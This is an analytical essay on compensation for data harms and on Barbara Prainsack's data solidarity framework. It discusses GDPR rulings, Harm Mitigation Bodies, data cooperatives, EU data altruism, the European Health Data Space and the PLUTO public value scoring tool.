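These rulings improve Paula's position. The GDPR entitles her to ask the shops where they got her details, and Brillen Rottler concerned a company that had refused such a request. She could now probably sue the shops for not answering, without proving which doctor shared her details, so her case is a weaker example of someone the law can't help. But she would have to go to court soon after a miscarriage, and any award would be for the shops' failure to answer, not for the months of advertisements. The rulings don't help Mustafa unless the airline obtained his browsing history illegally.

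The gap is widest for people harmed by other people's data. McMahon and colleagues mention a man whose credit card limit fell because other customers of the shops he used had poor repayment records. The Court of Justice has also narrowed this gap. In December 2023, it held that if a lender draws strongly on a credit score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts. But Article 82 provides no compensation when a fair and lawful procedure still goes wrong.

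### Cost and false claims

Because a Harm Mitigation Body asks only for plausibility, it would knowingly support some people whom data use hadn't harmed. Suppose ten people fail to get a mortgage, and there is a one in five chance in each case that misuse of data was the reason. A court that requires misuse to be more likely than not the cause would pay nobody, although misuse probably harmed about two of them. A Harm Mitigation Body could find all ten cases plausible and pay all ten, although about eight probably failed for other reasons. This is defensible if the payments are support for people in difficulty, but it is expensive.

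A recent cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic agency gives an idea of the scale. Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the EU Court of Justice, said on television that all 1.2 million people whose data the attackers stole had a right to compensation for moral harm. According to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026), she also warned that the state wouldn't have enough resources to cope. At €100 each, compensation would total €120 million. Many of these people might fail the body's test of significant harm, but someone would still have to review their claims.

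McMahon and colleagues answer that the body could pay only part of each loss, that an informal procedure avoids legal fees, and that contributions could rise if too many people preferred the body to the courts. They expect group claims to be rare, partly because companies worried about their reputation will settle them quickly. This seems optimistic, since a state agency that issues driving licences, for instance, can't lose customers to a competitor.

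Some claims would also be dishonest. In Brillen Rottler, a man subscribed to a company's newsletter, asked for access to his data and demanded €1,000 when the company refused. According to the law firm Freshfields, the company alleged that he had done the same to many others. CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* calls such claimants "GDPR hoppers". The Court of Justice of the European Union told judges to consider, among other things, whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so and how soon afterwards they asked for access.

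False claims would be easier to make to a body that requires only a letter than to a court. McMahon and colleagues have a good answer to claims that are merely mistaken. If many petitioners wrongly blame the same practice, they argue, the body learns about a public fear and can try to calm it. They say much less about fraud. Panels could call in independent experts, and low, discretionary payments would make hopping less profitable, but such payments would also make the body less useful to people with real losses.

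### Would it let companies off?

A common fund does little to deter bad practice. If every company pays the same share of its profits, careful companies subsidise careless ones, and neither kind saves money by improving. Article 82 doesn't aim at deterrence either, since its purpose, as DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, notes, is to compensate and not to punish. But under Article 82, the company at fault pays the compensation itself.

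The fund could charge companies more when their data cause more harm, as insurers do with bad drivers. But it would have to know which company caused which harm, and the proposal is meant to help people who can't find that out. The fund could probably set charges this way only in the clearest cases.

A company might also use the body as an excuse, telling critics that a public institution looks after anyone who gets hurt. It might even benefit from an apology the institution made on its behalf. McMahon and colleagues reply that the body would only supplement the law. Companies would still have to reduce risks, data protection authorities would still fine them, and a petitioner could still sue, in which case the body would pause the petition until the court had finished. This is a fair answer where regulators are strong, but where they are weak the body might reduce the political pressure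 to strengthen them, especially if taxpayers fund it.

The objections are mostly reasons to start small, with a levy, modest payments and a good record of reported harms. That record would be useful even if the payments proved unaffordable. Prainsack and Buyx knew of no such fund in 2016, and no country seems to have created a Harm Mitigation Body since. McMahon and colleagues themselves thought the idea needed more work before it could be considered for use in practice.

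### Owning data together

Collective ownership would give people a say before something goes wrong, whereas harm mitigation helps them afterwards. In *Logged out*, Prainsack examines one form of collective ownership, the data commons. The model comes from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities look after shared pastures and fisheries. Ostrom found that successful communities tend to have clear boundaries, rules that members help to make, monitoring, and penalties for breaking the rules. These communities own the resource jointly and can keep outsiders away from it.

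The rules don't carry over simply to data. A pasture suffers when too many cows graze on it, so the village limits the cows. Data don't run out this way, and the greater danger is that a few powerful users will get most of the benefit. Villagers also know who belongs to the village, whereas the people behind a health dataset may number in the millions, may not know they contributed, and may include contributors' relatives, about whom the data also reveal something. Even someone who never contributed can be harmed when a company applies patterns found in the data to her.

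Prainsack therefore asks whom a data commons excludes, and from what. She distinguishes four kinds of exclusion:

- *Contributing data.* A commons that collects data only through smartphones leaves out many of the very old.
- *Using the data.* A small clinic may have permission to use a database but no staff who can analyse it.
- *Benefiting from the data.* Patients may contribute to the development of a drug that they can't afford.
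- *Governing the commons.* Contributors may have no vote on who gets access.

Exclusion is bad only when it causes undue harm. Contributors may want an insurer kept away from their genetic data, for example.

Prainsack also adds access to harm mitigation to Ostrom's list of principles. The existing principles cover disputes and penalties, but these work best when people know who broke a rule. In a data commons, someone may be harmed even if everyone followed the rules.

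In another chapter of the book that Krutzinna and Floridi edited, Ernst Hafen explains how his data cooperatives would work. Members store encrypted copies of their records on a common platform, and only the account holder has the key. Each member has one vote, whatever the value of their data, and the members elect the board and decide how to spend the income. The cooperative negotiates access with researchers and drug companies, and it can insist that they publish negative results too. Like Prainsack, Hafen opposes paying individuals. He argues that the value comes from combining many people's data, and that payment would spoil the motive for sharing, as it can with blood donation.

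Hafen's example is MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015. In one of its projects, more than 8,000 people downloaded an app for recording hay fever symptoms, which researchers could compare with pollen data. Hafen admits that cooperatives are hard to govern democratically when their membership is very large, and that they can't raise their initial funding by selling shares to investors.

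Hafen and Prainsack differ mainly over control. Hafen wants account holders to decide on every use of their data, and the members as a group to decide matters such as the board and the budget. Prainsack wants individual control to end once somebody has donated. Hafen's arrangement is easier to reconcile with European law, and a wary donor would probably prefer it, but it does less for people who aren't members. A woman outside the scheme who pays more for insurance because of a pattern in the members' data can't close an account or vote, whereas a Harm Mitigation Body would be open to her.

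## From data donation to data solidarity

Donors and cooperatives can decide only about their own data, and Prainsack's later work focuses more on rules for whole societies. She and her colleagues set out a framework they call data solidarity in December 2022, in the white paper where they questioned the word "donation". Its premise is that societies should share both the benefits and the risks of data use.

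Prainsack takes her definition of solidarity from her earlier work with Alena Buyx, which describes it as a practice of supporting others with whom one recognises a relevant similarity. The similarity can be modest. If a woman with diabetes lets researchers use her records because other people have diabetes too, she acts in solidarity with them, even if they have nothing else in common. Solidarity requires action, so sympathy alone isn't enough.

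Prainsack distinguished three levels of solidarity in *I am not idealizing solidarity*, an interview with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer (2024). One person may help another, a group may make a habit of such help, and a law or institution may eventually make it binding, as public health insurance does. Data solidarity is mostly about the third level, so it can include taxes and bans, which are not voluntary.

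### The three pillars

The first pillar is to support uses of data that are likely to create a lot of public value at an acceptable risk. Governments could ease the rules for such uses or pay for them. The white paper's example is Findata, a Finnish authority that began work in 2020. Researchers who needed health records from several organisations used to ask each one separately, whereas Findata collects the records, combines them and issues one permit. Prainsack and colleagues like the idea but complain of long waits and of fees between €250 and €3,000. They also object that Findata treats companies and non-profits alike.

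The second pillar is to prevent harm and to support people who suffer it anyway. Governments would ban dangerous uses, with fines large enough to deter even the biggest companies. The white paper keeps the Harm Mitigation Bodies from the earlier work and adds a model for them, Vienna's patient advocacy office, which can pay a patient up to €100,000 even when nobody can prove malpractice.

The third pillar is to return part of the commercial profits from data to the public. One way is a tax on data use, which could also pay for Harm Mitigation Bodies. Another is a benefit-sharing agreement, like those that mining companies make with nearby communities. The data behind a search engine, however, come from people all over the world, and Prainsack and colleagues admit that it would be hard to say which community should benefit. A tax avoids this problem, but data can be in several countries at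 once, so governments would have to agree on who may tax them.

Much of this continues the 2019 essay. Harm mitigation and the distrust of corporate power remain, and the essay's idea of indirect reciprocity now describes how solidarity-based institutions work in general. The essay also mentioned public value, but the structured way of assessing it, the prohibitions and the profit sharing are new.

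The new parts repair a weakness in the essay's case against the iLeviathan. Donating data takes nothing away from Google, but a tax or a ban would, and neither requires anyone to donate. Prainsack and colleagues argue that everyone in a digital society contributes to the value of data, including people who hardly use digital services, because institutions record their lives and public money pays for the education and infrastructure that companies rely on.

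That argument may apply too broadly. Public roads and schools also help bakeries make money, and bakeries repay the public through ordinary taxes. Prainsack and colleagues reply that digital companies can easily move profits to low-tax countries, and that people who get a service in exchange for their data pay no sales tax on it. These are good reasons to close the loopholes, but weaker reasons for a special tax on data, which would be hard to collect.

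The pillars also do little for the parent who depends on one company's service, since taxing the company doesn't give her another way to reach the school. In the interview with Pfeffer, Prainsack goes further and calls for digital infrastructure that the public owns and controls democratically. She includes large language models, the AI systems that generate and translate text, because public bodies that depend on private ones lose expertise and control. A public alternative could help the parent if it were good enough for the school to use. Prainsack doesn't estimate what it would cost.

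### Kinds of use instead of kinds of data

European data protection law gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, such as data about health or religion. Prainsack and colleagues want regulators to look mainly at what people do with data. If a lender discovers that people who buy sports goods online are more likely to default on their mortgages, a record of someone's new running shoes becomes a reason to refuse her a loan. Even data that don't come from people can hurt them, as when an insurer uses measurements of local toxins against the residents.

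The white paper sorts data uses into four types:

| Type | Public value | Risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | A hospital reuses de-identified urine samples for disease research | Support it |
| B | Low | Low | A clothing company tailors advertisements to customers' tastes | Share the profits with the public |
| C | High | High | An NGO studies former members of organised crime to learn how to make financial crime easier to report | Stop it unless the risk can fall to an acceptable level |
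| D | Low | High | A social media company looks for ways to make people who post hateful content more active | Ban it |

The white paper mistakenly classes a type C use as type B once the risk has fallen. Type B uses have little public value, and making a study safer doesn't make it less valuable, so by the paper's own definitions the use should become type A. The difference matters because governments would support the NGO's study as type A but not as type B.

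In another type C example, a public transport company studies passengers' movements to find out when to run more trains. It could use the same information to raise fares at the busiest times, which would hurt poorer passengers who have no other way to travel. A law barring the company from using the data to set fares would remove most of the risk while keeping most of the value.

The contrast with existing law is somewhat exaggerated, since the GDPR also requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes. Regulating by kind of data is also easier in one respect, because an inspector can see that a file contains diagnoses before anyone has used it, but has to predict what a company will do with it. Still, the mortgage example shows that a list of sensitive data will always miss something, so a regulator probably needs to consider both the kind of data and its use.

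### Why consent isn't enough

One argument against relying on individual consent is that people who get several requests a day, often when they need a service quickly, stop reading them. Prainsack and colleagues argue that people's right to control their data turns into a duty to manage it, which puts those who lack the time or skill at a disadvantage. Anyone who refuses consent may also lose access to the service.

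Better design or stricter rules about what companies can demand might solve these problems. A harder problem is that consent covers only the person who gives it. Better consent forms for the study that linked sports goods to defaults would not help a shopper who wasn't in it.

Prainsack and colleagues would keep individual consent where it protects privacy and dignity, for instance in medicine and insurance. They also want societies to treat data as collective property, governed by nations, communities or commons. They still oppose paying individuals for data.

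Collective property carries its own danger because it includes the right to sell. A government short of money might sell access to hospital records over the objections of many patients. Individual consent may protect patients fairly well against a health ministry, even though it protects them poorly against Google. Prainsack and colleagues insist that good mechanisms must protect individual rights when they conflict with collective goods, but they do not say how a minority could stop such a sale.

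In this framework, donating data usually counts as solidarity, depending on the donor's motives and what the data are for. But solidarity can also mean withholding data from a powerful corporation, or not recording some part of life. A patient who refuses to give her records to a company that overcharges other patients for its drugs may be acting in solidarity with them. According to the University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025), distinguishing solidarity from sharing also guards against moral blackmail, in which someone uses the language of solidarity to make people feel guilty for keeping their data to themselves.

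### Data altruism in European law

The European Union chose the term "data altruism" instead of "data donation". Its Data Governance Act of 2022 created a scheme in which people consent to the use of their personal data for purposes of general interest, such as scientific research, without seeking a reward. Non-profit organisations can register to collect the data and pass them on.

Prainsack and colleagues object that altruism goes only from giver to receiver, whereas solidarity goes both ways. They also think the idea of altruism treats helping others as a sacrifice of one's own interests. This seems a little unfair to altruists, who can enjoy helping, and the Act doesn't require donors to hold any view about human motives. The practical difference is more important. The scheme makes it easier for volunteers to give data but doesn't tax or ban anything companies do with the data they already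 have.

Experts already had doubts about the scheme while the Act was still a proposal. For *The application of data altruism in clinical research*, Lalova-Spinks, Meszaros and Huys (2023) interviewed 14 people in 2021, mostly data protection officers and legal experts. Most liked the idea but criticised the mechanism. One pointed out that a company could hardly return a patient's data if it had already relied on them to get a product approved. Others feared that companies would pool and sell the data, or expected certain kinds of people to donate more readily than others, which would unbalance the datasets. The interview sample is small, but the Dutch study of step counts did find an imbalance of this kind.

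The scheme may soon lose its separate law. In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would repeal the Data Governance Act and move what remains of it, including the altruism framework, into the Data Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package would weaken the safeguards meant to make altruism organisations trustworthy and shift power towards companies that hold data. According to the Council of the EU, EU leaders asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft report that two committees of the European Parliament published in June.

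### The European Health Data Space

Prainsack has been more critical of another European law, the European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in March 2025. It lets researchers, companies and public bodies apply for permits to use health data for purposes other than treating the patient. In an ICT&Health interview that April, *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack called the regulation a missed opportunity. She said it gives too little attention to differences in power and very little detail on how companies will share their profits with the people whose data they use.

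The regulation supports her point about profits. Applicants pay fees tied to the cost of providing the data, but a company that uses the data to develop a profitable product doesn't have to share the profits with the public. It does have to publish its results, which is of some benefit to the public.

The regulation's rules on harm are closer to data solidarity than Prainsack's criticism suggests. They forbid anyone to use the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance or offering them worse terms for a job. These are bans on kinds of use, as the second pillar recommends. Patients can also opt out, but the bans protect those who don't. Prainsack would go further and make every user, public or private, show that its work serves public value, with citizens' representatives helping to judge. That would require a way to measure public value.

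### Scoring public value

PLUTO, the Public Value Assessment Tool, is a free online questionnaire that Prainsack and colleagues at the University of Vienna developed for this purpose. *PLUTO/PubVal* (El-Sayed and Prainsack, 2022) introduced the first version, which had 31 questions. The current version has 25 questions about who wants to use the data, who benefits, who bears the risks and what safeguards exist. Companies can use it to assess their own projects, and citizens can use it to assess companies that have asked for their data.

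Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) explain in *PLUTO* that each answer carries a weight that counts towards either risk or benefit. On the risk scale, for example, an organisation gets two points in its favour if it has a procedure for answering public requests for information and two points against if it doesn't. The software then converts both totals to a scale from −1 to 1 and places the project in one of the four types. The developers introduced this common scale because an early version put too many projects in type C, even when testers deliberately answered for another type.

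Adding up points fits badly with the definition of public value, which requires that no person or group is likely to suffer significant and undue harm. A company can offset a serious risk to one group with good procedures elsewhere. The scoring is also generous to companies that answer "I don't know". The software leaves that answer out of the calculation, so a company that admits it has no procedure loses two points, while one that claims not to know loses none.

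The developers consulted experts in several rounds and then tested the tool with 12 people without specialist knowledge. The participants used it to assess an invented company, Diagnosys AI, whose diagnostic service the researchers had designed as a type D case. They gave the tool an average usability score of 91.67 out of 100, although several first took "benefit" to mean the company's profit. One participant was pleased that the tool made all the ethical judgements for users.

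The developers made these judgements when they chose the weights. In a 2025 article on PLUTO, Prainsack and colleagues report that they tried the tool on real cases and adjusted the weights until the scores matched their own assessments. The tool therefore applies their judgement more consistently, but neither this exercise nor the usability test can show that the judgement is right. In an example from the article, an advertising company might argue that its personalised advertisements create public value by leading people to buy more sustainable products.

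Prainsack and colleagues are open about this. They publish the weights, call PLUTO a prototype and invite communities to change the questions to suit their own values. The website warns people not to base any decision on the score alone (El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues, 2023, in *PLUTO*). This approach works well for a farming village that wants to discuss a university's project, but less well for a regulator, because if everyone can change the weights, type A results from two organisations may mean different things.

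The same difficulty arises with the worry that companies will cheat. Prainsack told Pfeffer that public value is harder to game than "public interest", since powerful companies often succeed in claiming that everything they do is in the public interest. A company does have to be more specific when it answers 25 questions. But experts at a workshop in Berlin pointed out that anyone can look up which answers score best. Koesten and colleagues reply that PLUTO is for people who want to assess themselves honestly and that nothing depends on the result. They concede that regulators would need audits.

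This reply fails if policymakers follow Prainsack's own advice. She told ICT&Health that they should build a public value assessment into the European Health Data Space for every secondary use. Companies would then have a lot to gain from a good score. The white paper's proposal to demand more evidence from large companies than from small ones would help if someone checks the evidence.

So far the tool has had modest use. Koesten and colleagues mention a non-profit in Kenya and some European public health bodies among those interested in adopting it. In October 2025 Prainsack and others launched DTH-Lab's 51-page guide *Putting data solidarity into practice*, which gives separate advice to local and national policymakers, businesses and charities. It covers PLUTO and Harm Mitigation Bodies but, judging by the table of contents, has only about two pages on benefit-sharing agreements. Profit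 sharing seems to be the least developed of the three pillars, although it would probably cost the companies the most.

### Outsiders and justice

Prainsack accepts that people who support those they recognise something in common with may neglect everyone else. She told Pfeffer that every inside has an outside and that solidarity isn't always good, so it matters who sets the criteria for belonging. For example, a migrant without legal status may appear in a hospital's data but have no right to the insurance those data help to improve.

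The same can happen between countries. A tax that a company pays in Ireland does little for its users in Kenya. In a 2022 comment in The Lancet Digital Health, Prainsack and colleagues suggest that corporate taxes could reduce the gap between the countries where digital companies operate and those where they pay tax. Governments that now receive the money would have to give some of it up, and solidarity among their own citizens gives them no obvious reason to.

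*Just data?* (Hummel and Braun, 2020) describes justice as what everyone is owed, whoever they are, while solidarity goes beyond this minimum and depends on people's ties to one another. The two can conflict. *Data justice and data solidarity* (Braun and Hummel, 2022) gives the example of a contact-tracing app. People may share their movements out of solidarity during a pandemic, and the police may then use the data to investigate protesters.

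Braun and Hummel nevertheless think that justice needs solidarity in practice. A man who is refused a loan may blame bad luck until he meets others like him who were also refused. By comparing their cases, they may discover an injustice and get others to act on it. But people can also show solidarity with the already privileged, so Braun and Hummel want standards of justice to guide it. The white paper largely accepts this, and its ban on high-risk uses would protect people whether or not anyone feels connected to them.

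Another objection is that donors may not know whom they are supporting. *A solidarity paradox* examines how health registers built by welfare states now feed a global data economy. It argues that this economy relies on people's solidarity while departing from the public purposes that made them willing to contribute. Since many future uses are still undecided, people can't tell who will benefit. This is a difficulty for a definition of solidarity based on recognising a similarity with others. A public value assessment would help once somebody proposes a particular use, but by then the data are already in the register.

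At an online seminar in 2025, Nchangwi Munung responded to a talk by Prainsack by asking what solidarity could mean where governments have little power over companies. The University of Cape Town reports that her example was South Africa, where the companies Investec and Mediclinic offer genetic testing and collect data that African researchers badly need. Munung suggested that a company that shares such data responsibly could be acting in solidarity. She also suggested that where taxes are hard to enforce, corporate social responsibility (voluntary good works) might encourage companies to share it.

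Prainsack and colleagues reject corporate social responsibility as a form of profit sharing because the company keeps control and doesn't answer to the public. Munung's suggestion to use it is reasonable as a stopgap, and she didn't offer it as a substitute for enforceable rules. A researcher in Johannesburg who needs African genetic data now would gain little by waiting for a data tax, though she should expect the company to stop sharing if it stops being profitable to share.
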